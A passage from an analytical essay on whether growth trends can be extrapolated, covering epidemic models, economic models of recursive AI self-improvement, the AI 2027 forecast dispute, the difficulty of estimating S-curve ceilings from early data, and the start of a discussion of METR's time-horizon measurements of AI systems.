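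Expecting a trend to continue is a reasonable starting point, as long as it doesn't become the final answer. Nvidia's quarterly revenue from data centres grew about fifteenfold in three years, and by Lindy's law it would have an even chance of growing at that rate for three more. One critic of the essay pointed out that investors evidently don't believe this, or the company's shares would cost many times as much. Investors have no complete model of the chip industry, but they know enough about factories and customers' budgets to see that the default is a poor forecast. Alexander's choice between an explicit model and a black box leaves out people like them, who can give reasons to expect a slowdown but can't say when it will come.

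He has a strong argument against anyone who says "never". By Lindy's law, if the frightening level is two years away at the current pace, a seven-year-old trend has a 78% chance of lasting long enough to reach it. If the level is ten years away, the chance is 41%. In that case, Lindy's law supports someone who thinks the trend will probably end first, and anyone confident that AI will reach that level on the current trend has to explain why.

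## The view that an exponential claim needs a mechanism

Someone who says that a process grows exponentially because it feeds on itself is explaining the growth, unlike someone who follows the continuation rule. Others can then fairly ask why growth should be proportional to size and what would stop it.

*The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), by the philosopher Karl Popper, contains the classic argument for asking for a mechanism. Popper was attacking the idea that history follows laws of development that would let us predict its course. He argued that a law of nature holds everywhere and at all times, whereas a trend is a fact about one stretch of history. He accepted that trends exist but held that they persist only while the conditions behind them do. One of his examples was population growth, which can go on for thousands of years and then change within a decade.

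Popper thought people could still predict from a trend if they found the conditions it depends on. They would then have a law of the form "whenever these conditions hold, there will be a trend of this kind". To find the conditions, they have to keep trying to imagine circumstances in which the trend would disappear. For instance, Marx had described a trend towards the accumulation of means of production, and Popper pointed out that it would hardly persist in a rapidly shrinking population.

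### An epidemic whose ceiling is known in advance

Epidemiologists can often do what Popper asked. Suppose that each person who catches a disease would infect two others if everyone they met could still catch it, and that people who recover are immune. (In the simple epidemic described earlier nobody recovered, so everyone caught the disease in the end.) Let s be the share of the population that can still catch it and i the share that is ill, and measure time in average lengths of an illness. Then

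s′ = −2si

i′ = (2s − 1)i

Over the course of one illness, each ill person infects 2s others and recovers once, so i′ = (2s − 1)i. At the start s is almost 1, so i′ is almost equal to i and the number of ill people grows exponentially. If the illness lasts ten days, that number doubles about once a week. By the time 5% of people have caught the disease, the growth rate has dropped by a tenth. When half have caught it, 2s − 1 is zero and the number of ill people peaks.

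The epidemic continues after the peak because the 15% of the population who are ill at that point go on infecting others, though each now infects fewer than one other person on average. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives i = 1 − s + ½ ln s. The epidemic ends when i returns to zero, which happens at s = 0.20, so about 80% of people eventually catch the disease.

| People each case infects at the start | Share who have caught it at the peak | Share ill at the peak | Share who catch it in the end |
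|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 6% | 58% |
| 2 | 50% | 15% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 30% | 94% |

Even in the first week, while the curve still looks exponential, anyone who knows the figure in the first column can work out the one in the last. Contact tracing can provide the first figure, so the forecaster doesn't have to wait for the curve to bend. The model also gives the conditions that would change the forecast. If people cut their contacts by a quarter, each case infects 1.5 others and the ceiling drops from 80% to 58%. If they cut them by more than half, there is no epidemic. Real people don't mix evenly, and they change their behaviour as the news gets worse, so an actual forecast would be rougher than this, but an epidemiologist could look for the reasons it was wrong.

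### AI research that speeds up AI research

The corresponding argument about AI is that better AI systems do more research, which produces better AI systems. Whether this makes progress exponential depends on two numbers that are usually missing from the argument.

Let A be the level of AI capability, measured for example by how much less computing power a task needs than it once did, and let E be the research effort that goes into raising it. In a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, and that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI, the growth rate of A is

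A′/A = kE^λ A^(−β)

The exponent λ is the return to research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, but λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues report from earlier work that steady growth has required ever more research in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so β is above zero there.

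Now suppose that AI systems do the research, and that effort rises in proportion to their capability. Replacing E with A gives

A′/A = kA^(λ−β)

When A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Growth is exponential only if λ and β are equal. If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, and capability reaches infinity at a finite date. If β is 1.25 instead, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long, and growth falls behind any exponential. The table assumes λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

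| β | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.9 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 24 months | 57 months | 25 years |

An exactly exponential takeoff is therefore a borderline case, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "knife-edge" between growth that fizzles out and growth that accelerates by itself. Even people who believe most firmly in the feedback have no particular reason to expect an exponential. Growth can still be nearly exponential for a while. If β exceeds λ by only 0.02, each doubling takes 1.4% longer than the last, and after ten doublings the doubling time has risen by just 15%. Calling such a process exponential is accurate enough for most purposes, but it requires a reason to think β and λ are that close.

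### The ceiling in the feedback equation

The feedback equation has no ceiling, so it cannot be the whole story either. Multiplying it by the damping term of the logistic curve gives

A′ = kA^(1+λ−β)(1 − A/L)

With λ = 1 and β = 0.8 again, and a ceiling L a thousand times the starting level, the percentage growth rate rises until capability reaches a sixth of the ceiling, where the rate is 2.3 times its starting value. The rate then falls, and the inflection point comes at about 55% of the ceiling. The whole curve is an S-curve, but its percentage growth rate keeps rising through more than a hundredfold increase in capability, so someone expecting a takeoff and someone expecting a sigmoid could both be describing it.

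The damping term here is a guess about shape, unlike the one for the epidemic, where running out of people to infect produces the slowdown. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, tries to say what AI research would run out of. He supposes that any given approach to AI has a frontier, and that improvements get harder to find as systems approach it. He then defines a reproduction number for AI research, much like the number of people each case infects:

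R = χa/σ

Here a is how much a gain in capability would raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how fast research gets harder. If R is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one in the next round of development. With constant values and no delays, R is λ/β. As capability nears the frontier, σ grows without limit and R falls to zero, so a period of self-amplifying progress ends by itself. A new architecture or scientific idea could move the frontier outwards and start another such period.

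Burtsev also includes the time a gain takes to produce a better research tool. Putting more resources into research speeds up amplification only to a point, because nobody can use a better system before it exists. If R is 2 and a round of development takes six months, a small extra gain can at most double every six months.

Burtsev's simulations compare different strengths of feedback under the same ceiling. Without feedback, AI takes 24 years to reach a level he labels general intelligence, and 72 more to reach one he labels superintelligence. With the strongest feedback he tried, the two steps take 4.5 years and less than six months. With the weakest, R never reaches 1, so the feedback is never strong enough to sustain itself, but it still shortens the second step from 72 years to 53. Burtsev took the 24 years from expert surveys and chose the feedback strengths for illustration, so none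 of these figures is a forecast.

Strong feedback into research doesn't guarantee progress if the ceiling is close. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten (2023) pointed out that aerospace engineers went from slide rules to supercomputers after the 1960s, while the records for aircraft speed and rocket size hardly moved. The commenter also noted that nobody knows of a comparable physical limit for intelligence, which means that the ceiling, L in the equation, is unknown.

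### Growth that investment pays for

Past AI progress could have been exponential without any of this feedback. Return to the equation with research effort E, and suppose that investors increase E by a fixed percentage every year. If A grows too fast, ideas get harder to find faster than effort rises, and growth slows. If A grows too slowly, effort outruns the difficulty, and growth speeds up. It settles where

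growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

This works for any positive λ and β, so neither parameter has to take an exact value. Steadily rising investment is a much more natural source of steady exponential growth than feedback is, and it would produce a straight line on a logarithmic chart of past AI progress.

The investment rose steeply. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, and that the computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Most of the money has come from outside investors rather than customers.

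The two kinds of growth would lead to very different outcomes if investors stopped increasing their spending. Suppose that the efficiency of AI algorithms has been tripling every year, that λ and β are both 1, and that AI systems contribute nothing to research. If effort then stays at its present level, efficiency rises by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. After five years it is 6.5 times its present level, compared with 243 times if effort had continued to triple. In Popper's terms, the exponential was a trend whose condition was rising investment. That condition can't hold for long, because spending that triples every year goes from 1% of the world economy to all of it in a little over four years.

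It may fail earlier for reasons unrelated to technology. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

Investment can also be part of a feedback loop. If better AI brings in more revenue, and companies spend that revenue on chips and researchers, growth feeds on itself. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this loop together with the technological one and finds that growth becomes explosive if the two combined outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation with all software research and 5% of research in other sectors automated, output reached infinity within six years. The loop is harder to specify when the money comes from investors hoping for future returns. They may invest more when they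 see a better model, but they may also stop for other reasons, such as higher interest rates.

### How strong the feedback is

Under the rule for investment-driven growth, dividing the past growth rate of A by the past growth rate of effort gives λ/β. Forecasters can use this ratio to estimate, before research is automated, whether automating it would lead to accelerating progress. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the conventional method. If algorithms have improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown, λ/β is above 1, and progress should accelerate once better algorithms supply the effort.

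Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson got an affirmative answer from this method in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked what would happen once AI systems could do all the work of AI research on a fixed stock of computer chips. Measuring effort by the number of human researchers, they found that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown. In their model, such systems could create far more advanced ones within months.

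Eth and Davidson examined two obstacles. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI could take months. They think developers could get around both, because better algorithms have also reduced the computing power that experiments and training runs need. That is plausible, but the estimate depends heavily on whether it is true. During the years they measured, both the number of researchers and their computing power grew. If some of the progress came from the extra computing power, counting only researchers overstates the return to researchers, and a million automated researchers sharing the same chips would achieve less than the model implies. The title of Epoch AI's analysis points to a related problem, that people or machines can do only so much research in parallel, which makes λ smaller.

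Cunningham and colleagues count computing power as part of research effort. They take algorithmic efficiency and research effort to have both tripled every year, so their λ/β is exactly 1. By this rough estimate, fully automated research whose effort rose in step with efficiency would be on the boundary between an explosion and a fizzle. A slightly different reading of the data would put it on one side or the other.

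AI systems don't yet do all the research, so the paper also considers how much each improvement in AI currently adds to research effort. It measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For growth to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

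To estimate the actual figure, they compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, the measured benefit of AI to programmers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated in a survey that a recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below 15%, and the authors think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. With λ and β both at 1 and no growth in other inputs, a 9% return would make each doubling of efficiency take about 35% longer than the last.

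This is decent evidence that feedback alone could not have sustained the growth of those years. It is much weaker evidence about today, because 9% is an average and the authors believe the return has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19%. The threshold is also uncertain. The paper lists estimates of yearly algorithmic progress as high as tenfold, and using tenfold instead of threefold lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% average. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore have started to grow much faster than threefold a year, and unless algorithms sped up to match, the return to effort is lower than the authors assumed.

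Even feedback above the threshold might last only a short time. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power for that process to zero, overall efficiency would at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will probably help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster. They also discuss evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in larger training runs. In the extreme case, better algorithms stop raising capability until companies can afford more computing power.

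A low reproduction number for one company may understate the feedback across the industry. Burtsev shows that several laboratories can each have a reproduction number below 1 and still amplify each other's progress. For example, if each gain at one of two laboratories leads to 0.7 of a further gain there and, through published papers or shared tools, 0.4 at its rival, the combined number is 1.1.

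### The AI 2027 forecast and its critic

The best-known recent dispute over whether a model of this sort deserves any trust concerned *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The AI Futures Project published a forecasting model alongside the scenario in April 2025 to estimate when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply.

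The simpler version of the model extends a trend in time horizons, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In the model, each doubling of the time horizon takes d times as much progress as the last. Growth is exponential if d is 1 and faster than exponential if d is less than 1. The modellers gave 45% of the weight to the faster case, with d = 0.9.

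That June, a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique, and in late 2025 the modellers replied in AI Futures Notes' *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Titotal objected that the model had neither "strong conceptual justifications or empirical validation", and that many different curves fit the past data. The modellers agreed about the curves. They rested their case on two reasons for expecting d to be below 1:

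- An AI system that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. If such a system is possible with a finite amount of computing power, time horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially.
- Long tasks depend heavily on general skills such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. Someone who can manage a thousand-year project needs little more to manage a two-thousand-year one, whereas going from one-minute to two-minute tasks requires a lot of separate pieces of knowledge.

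The argument from infinity is sound if one accepts its premises, but it concerns only where the curve ends. The modellers concede that time horizons could grow exponentially until shortly before that point, though they think this unlikely. The argument from general skills attempts to explain the path with a mechanism, but it doesn't supply a value for d. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, tried to get one by estimating how hard various doublings would be, before working out what his answers implied. Comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks gave a d of about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave about 0.7.

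These figures imply very different timelines. If the first doubling takes t months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, with d below 1, infinitely many doublings take t + td + td² + … = t/(1 − d) months. Starting from a doubling time of five months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 71 months if d is 0.93, after 17 months if d is 0.7, and after more than 40 years if d is 0.99.

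Titotal also noticed that the present time horizon doesn't appear in this sum. Whether AI systems can now do tasks of 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds, the formula reaches infinity on the same date. The modellers answered that anyone who lowers the present time horizon should also lengthen the present doubling time, since progress gets easier as systems become more capable. The feedback equation works that way, because its growth rate depends on A. Their own formula is a curve without that mechanism, so the user has to remember to make the adjustment.

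In the critique, titotal also found errors, including a bug whose correction moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months. All the corrections from titotal and another critic, plus a few from the modellers themselves, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

Titotal concluded that nobody should base life decisions on such models, and declined to offer an alternative, expecting it to be just as shaky. Titotal thought it better to choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The modellers replied that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone" and that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, has to guess whether AI will transform the profession before the degree pays off, and ignoring the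 question amounts to guessing that it won't.

They are right that the decision can't wait, but a model improves on intuition only if it adds information. The arithmetic here is exact, but the most important input, d, is itself an intuition. The model did make the assumptions clear enough for a stranger to find the bug and work out how much it mattered, which is hard to do with a hunch.

### Drivers the models leave out

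The argument about drivers that nobody has listed also applies to mechanism models. For example, a model of AI progress from early 2023 would have had no term for reasoning training, which developers introduced in 2024.

Modellers can answer that unknown limits are as easy to miss as unknown drivers. Few people who studied AI algorithms in 2023 would have thought to include residents' objections to data centres as a limit. Modellers can also say that the AI research models don't add up a list of drivers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate λ/β from total progress over the years, whatever caused it, so the estimate already includes the surprises of those years.

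This second answer works, but to use the estimate for the future, a forecaster has to assume that surprises will keep arriving about as often as before, so that λ/β stays roughly the same. This applies the continuation rule to a parameter instead of a curve. That may well be safer, since the ratio might hold steady even when a change in investment alters the curve. But Popper's question about conditions applies to the ratio as well.

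Contact tracing can answer this question for an epidemic. For AI research, the companies hold most of the relevant data. Cunningham and colleagues would like to know how much each company spends on researchers, experiments and running AI systems for research, and how fast each of these is growing. Ideally, a company would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and compare their progress. Because that would be expensive, they suggest instead asking research managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

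## Can early data tell an exponential from an S-curve?

When nobody has measured what drives a process, people try to predict its future from the shape of its past results. They need to tell whether growth has begun to slow and where it will stop. Statisticians treat this as a question of identifiability, which is whether data could, even in principle, single out one set of values for a model's parameters. *Think before you fit* (2025), an introduction for systems biologists, distinguishes parameters that even perfect data could not determine from those that the available data cannot determine, and the ceiling of an S-curve can be either kind.

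### Three exact readings

A logistic curve has three unknowns: the growth constant k, the ceiling L and the starting level. Three exact readings are enough to find all of them, however early they come. On a logistic curve, the gap between 1/y and 1/L shrinks by the same factor in every period. If a, b and c stand for 1/y at three equally spaced times, then (a − 1/L)(c − 1/L) = (b − 1/L)², which rearranges to

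1/L = (ac − b²)/(a + c − 2b)

The quantity in the earlier example starts at 1, doubles every year at first and has a ceiling of 1,000. Exact readings in years 1, 3 and 5 give the right ceiling, although the quantity has reached only 31 by year 5. The table shows the ceiling the formula gives if the last of the three readings is slightly wrong. Its final column uses years 7, 9 and 11 instead, and by year 11 the quantity has passed its inflection point.

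| Error in the last reading | Ceiling from years 1, 3 and 5 | Ceiling from years 7, 9 and 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% too low | 462 | 949 |
| 1% too low | 634 | 974 |
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% too high | 2,313 | 1,027 |
| 2% too high | No ceiling fits | 1,055 |

A 1% error in one early reading can more than double the estimated ceiling. With a 2% error, growth appears to be speeding up, and no logistic curve passes through the three points.

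*Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* explains this sensitivity through growth rates. Over a short stretch, a logistic curve is nearly an exponential with growth constant k(1 − y/L). Between the start and year five, that constant drops from 99.9% of k to 96.9%, and this drop of three percentage points is the only information in the data about the ceiling.

### Damping that leaves no trace

So far the forecaster has known that the curve is logistic, which is a lot to know. Sandberg and colleagues write S-shaped growth in general as

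y′ = kH(y)y

where H is the damping term, which falls from 1 to zero as y rises towards the ceiling. On a logistic curve it falls along a straight line.

Since H(y) = y′/(ky), a forecaster who knows k can calculate H at every level the quantity has already passed through. But the ceiling is the level at which H reaches zero, and the inflection point is the level at which H(y)y is largest. Early on, the quantity has reached neither level, so the forecaster has to assume a formula to extend H beyond the observed range.

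Sandberg and colleagues give an example in which the observed part contains no information at all:

H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

H is the smaller of the two numbers. It is 1 up to half the ceiling, so growth there is exactly exponential, and above that level it falls in a straight line to zero. Suppose two quantities follow this rule, with ceilings of 1,000 and a million, and both start at 1 and at first double every year. They are identical until just before the end of year nine. The first then grows by 58% in year ten and 17% in year eleven, while the second keeps doubling for about another ten years. Even infinitely many perfect readings from the first eight years would not show which was which.

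Sandberg and colleagues regard functions like this one as crude approximations to many real cases, although the formula looks contrived. Damping can appear suddenly when the people who come first differ from those who come later. Marketing textbooks divide the buyers of a new technology into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. Early sales come only from the first two groups. If the rest behave differently, those sales carry no information about when growth will slow or how many people will eventually buy.

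They also simulated two epidemics in a population split into a small group (10%) and a large group (90%). In one epidemic, 30% of the small group and 80% of the large group are immune, and everyone who catches the disease becomes infectious after a day. In the other, 10% of the small group and nobody in the large group is immune, but people in the large group take ten days to become infectious. The case counts match for about 18 days and then diverge sharply. The first epidemic can infect at most 25% of the population, and the second can infect up to 99%.

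Even a visible slowdown isn't enough to determine the ceiling. In the Richards model, a generalised logistic curve, H(y) = 1 − (y/L)^β, where β sets how late the damping comes. If growth has slowed by a tenth, then (y/L)^β = 0.1, and the ceiling is 100 times the present level if β is ½, ten times if β is 1, 3.2 times if β is 2 and 1.8 times if β is 4. Modellers who can't estimate β often simplify the model, for instance by setting β to 1. *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability* (2025) warns that this can give more precise estimates from a model that is further from the truth. Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty".

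### Simulated forecasts

In another, easier test, Sandberg and colleagues used a curve that really was logistic, with k and L both equal to 1. They took five readings, the last at 27% of the ceiling, and added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, which is larger than any of the first three true values. They started by treating every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely, then updated with Bayes's theorem. Over 500 repetitions, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 when k was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied its true value.

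They conclude that knowing more about the dynamics improves the estimate, but these averages are weak support for that. The right answer happens to be the middle of the range from 0 to 2, so a method that made no use of the data would have scored perfectly. The standard deviations were 0.14 with k unknown and 0.19 with k known. If these describe the spread between repetitions, a typical single estimate missed by about 0.18 with k unknown and 0.19 with k known. Knowing k would then have removed most of the bias without making individual forecasts more accurate. A real forecaster gets only one trial, which the authors say is far less certain than the average of 500.

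The mathematician John D. Cook tried something similar in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, without restricting the ceiling beforehand. He generated sets of 16 noisy points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and used standard software to find the best fit. When the points stopped at or before the inflection point, the software could not find a fit. When they extended to 88% of the ceiling, the estimates of the ceiling ranged from 0.83 to 1.70, and at 95% they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18.

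A software failure proves little, because another program might have returned a number. But one of Cook's readers repeated the exercise with a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values instead of a single best fit. With 10,000 points from the early part of the curve, the range for the growth constant was 0.91 to 1.01, and the true value was 1. The ceiling and the date of the inflection point remained poorly determined.

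Early in a logistic curve, y is approximately Leᵏ⁽ᵗ⁻ᵗ⁰⁾, where L is the ceiling and t0 is the date of the inflection point. If L is twice as large and t0 comes one doubling time later, the two changes cancel out. With a doubling time of one year, a curve with a ceiling of 1,000 and an inflection point in year ten therefore looks the same at first as one with a ceiling of 2,000 and an inflection point in year eleven. Daly, Gavaghan and colleagues (2018) call this parameter compensation in *Inference-based assessment of parameter identifiability in nonlinear biological models*.

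Sandberg and colleagues also report that early values on an S-curve are sensitive to k and largely insensitive to L, so early data can reveal more about k than about L. This reverses as the curve passes its inflection point. The table shows the effect on the quantity with a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Change in level if the ceiling is 10% higher | Change in level if k is 10% higher |
|---|---|---|
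| 5 | 0.3% | 40% |
| 10 | 5% | 33% |
| 15 | 10% | 2% |

In year five, a forecaster can estimate the doubling time very well and still have almost no idea of the ceiling. The ceiling is clear by year fifteen, but little growth remains to be forecast by then.

### Why a good fit doesn't pick the model

Forecasters often choose the curve that fits the data best. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, tested this practice on 29 models from the literature, which they sorted into three classes by when the inflection point comes. They simulated the data, so they knew which model had produced each series. They found it easier to identify a class of possible models than to identify the best model, and concluded that "measures of fit alone give inadequate guidance for model identification".

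They suggested combining forecasts from several models, and the combined forecasts tended to be more accurate than those from individual models. Combining makes sense when a forecaster can't tell which formula is right, but it can't add information about the ceiling that isn't in the data. If all the models share an error, their average will have it too.

*Population Dynamics and Conservation Implications of the Naturally Rewilded Milu Deer* fits an exponential and a logistic curve to counts of wild deer at Dongting Lake in China, and the two fit almost equally well. The researchers estimated the logistic curve by two statistical methods, both of which accounted for more than 98% of the variation. The two estimates differed by 1.3% for the growth rate and 8.7% for the population ceiling, which the researchers attribute to the herd not yet having reached its plateau. The 8.7% probably understates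 the uncertainty about the ceiling, because both methods used the same counts and assumed the same formula for how growth slows.

### Why fitted S-curves bend too soon

S-curves fitted to unfinished growth tend to place the inflection point too early, near the present, and the ceiling too low, near twice the current level. On a logistic curve these are the same mistake, because the inflection point comes at half the ceiling. In one epidemic that Sandberg and colleagues simulated, the fitted inflection point kept moving forward with the forecast date until the real one arrived. Someone who refitted the curve every day would have kept predicting that the epidemic was about to turn. Sandberg and colleagues see the same bias in failed forecasts of peak oil and COVID-19.

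Theodore Modis, a proponent of S-curves, estimated that he had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic curves over 22 years. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), he warned that every fitting program flattens the curve as early and as low as its constraints allow, and that noise makes this worse. To compensate, he fits each series several times with different weights on the data points and keeps the fit with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He attributed this to bad luck and said it was within his expected margin of error.

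Selective publication may be part of the cause. In the first table above, early readings that are too low produce a definite ceiling below the true one. Early readings that are too high produce a much higher ceiling or none, and a forecaster may take that for a failed fit and not publish it.

Sandberg and colleagues add that twice the current level, y, is a natural guess at the ceiling for someone who knows only that it is higher than y. With no sense of scale, that person might give the ceiling a 1/m chance of being more than m times y, which makes the median 2y. Lindy's law applies the same formula to time instead of height.

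As they point out, a growing quantity spends little time near the middle of its S-curve, so the assumption is less neutral than it sounds. The quantity with a ceiling of 1,000 takes 8.4 years to go from 1 to 250 and only 3.2 years to go from 250 to 750. They suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, because they have regularly seen true ceilings far above twice the current level. This habit is useful, but it can fail when damping comes late. With β equal to 4 in the Richards model, someone who sees growth slow by a tenth and assumes a logistic curve will put the ceiling at ten times the present level when it is really 1.8 times.

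### When an S-curve forecast is sound

Modis would fit an S-curve to something that multiplies and competes for a limited resource, or to data that already cover a large section of the curve. In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), he based a rule of thumb on some 35,000 simulated fits. If the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling should be within 20% of the true value. He put the confidence level at 90% in 1994 and 95% in his later article.

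The rule is hard to apply to unfinished growth, because a forecaster can't tell whether the data cover half the curve without knowing the ceiling. In 2007, Modis wrote of data that cover half of the fitted curve, but fitted ceilings drift towards twice the current level, so almost any growing quantity can seem to be about halfway up.

Judging whether growth follows an S-curve is safer once it has clearly passed its inflection point. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* applies the Richards model to the second wave of SARS in Toronto in 2003, which reached its inflection point on 24 May. With data up to 25 May, the model estimated that there would eventually be 223 cases, with a range of 200 to 247. With four more days of data it estimated 271, and from 2 June its estimates stayed close to 249. The researchers could have detected the inflection point about a week after it happened.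 That is soon enough to help a hospital, but too late for anyone who needed to know in early May whether the wave was about to end.

Forecasting a turning point before it happens requires information from outside the curve. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of the Zika outbreak in Brazil, inferred that the turning point would probably come before May 2016 because mosquitoes there become scarce from May each year. When the study fixed a date for the turning point in advance, its estimates of the final number of cases stabilized as data came in. The closer the assumed date was to the real turning point, the closer those estimates were to the one from the full data.

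The ceiling is the most useful thing to know independently of the early data. In the earlier model of an epidemic with recovery, it can be calculated from the number of people each case infects at the start. Sandberg and colleagues point out that this number is very uncertain for a new disease. But even a range as wide as 1.5 to 3 puts the ceiling between 58% and 94% of the population, a much narrower range than an early curve fit gives.

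A forecaster who knows the ceiling can also estimate timing. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* recommends drawing a pure exponential first and then estimating how far the real curve will lag behind it. A logistic curve that starts far below its ceiling reaches half the ceiling about one doubling time after the exponential does. In the Richards model, the delay is about 3.5 doubling times if β is ½ and 0.2 if β is 2. If the quantity doubles every year, a forecaster who knows only that β is between ½ and 2 can still place the halfway point in a window of a little over three years.

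Another option is to measure something other than growth. During an epidemic, blood tests for antibodies show how many people have had the disease, and so how much room is left for it to spread. Such measurements can also show whether a plateau would last if conditions changed. *Microbial Primer* estimates that cultures of a marine alga level off at between 3.1 and 3.4 million cells per millilitre. The growth curve didn't show why, but staining and counting the dead cells showed that living cells were still dividing at the plateau, about as fast as others were dying.

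### "So use the exponential"

A good fit, often cited as a reason to extend an exponential, rules out some ceilings, but which ones depends on the assumed damping. If the data match an exponential with a known k to within 5%, a logistic ceiling must be at least about 20 times the present level. Under the rule H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L), where damping starts at half the ceiling L, the ceiling need only be twice the present level. If damping sets in more abruptly still, the ceiling could be just above the last reading. In *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*, data from the early growth of simulated balls of cells similarly showed only that their final size had to be larger than any size observed so far.

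A good S-curve fit to early data is no stronger as evidence than a good exponential fit. Before the inflection point, the same data will usually fit S-curves with a wide range of ceilings, so a good fit with a nearby ceiling is only weak evidence that the real ceiling is near. Schmidt, Emelko and Thompson (2020) warn in *Recognizing Structural Nonidentifiability* that misleading models can still fit extremely well.

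A forecaster who uses an exponential because nobody can estimate the ceiling is still assuming a value for it. An exponential is a logistic curve whose ceiling, L, is infinite (1/L = 0), and early data support an infinite ceiling no better than they support many finite ones.

Over a short period, the choice between an exponential and an S-curve hardly matters. For year six, the exponential gives 64, and the true value is 60 if the ceiling is 1,000. The error is smaller with any higher ceiling, so the forecaster can ignore the ceiling as long as it is at least 1,000. For year ten, the exponential gives about twice the true value if the ceiling is 1,000, but is almost exactly right if the ceiling is a million. A forecaster who uses the exponential for year ten is therefore assuming that the ceiling is well above 1,000.

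Any assumption about how high the ceiling is likely to be has to come from outside the data. Suppose that a quantity has reached 32 and that its growth so far is consistent with any higher ceiling. Someone who uses the rule that puts the median ceiling at twice the current level gives a 3% chance that the ceiling is above 1,000. Someone who considers every order of magnitude from 32 to 32 million equally likely gives a 75% chance. Both have seen the same data, and they may agree about the growth rate.

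Predicting a slowdown too early also causes different problems from predicting it too late. Sandberg and colleagues are most worried about predicting the inflection point too early, because people often have to act before growth slows. A hospital manager who trusts a fitted S-curve may stop adding beds in the week before the worst of an epidemic. If she extends the exponential instead, she will have enough beds that week, but if she extends it for long enough, she will order far too many, because the curve will eventually exceed the city's population.

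## A test case: the time horizons of AI systems

METR measures an AI system's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete. Time horizons are the best-known measurements of AI progress, and METR fitted an exponential curve to them. In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the same measurements and found that the inflection point had already passed. On METR's curve, AI systems would be able to do month-long software tasks by about 2029, whereas the logistic curve levels off at roughly four hours. METR has since measured newer systems, and these measurements provide a test of both curves.

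### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. A skilled person can do 66 of them in one to thirty seconds each; one example is picking out which of four files is a shell script. Most of the others take from a minute to 30 hours, and seven are research engineering problems of eight hours each. The researchers timed professionals on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, but had to estimate it for 21 tasks.

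Each AI system then tried each task about eight times. METR models the chance that a system completes a task of length t as

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

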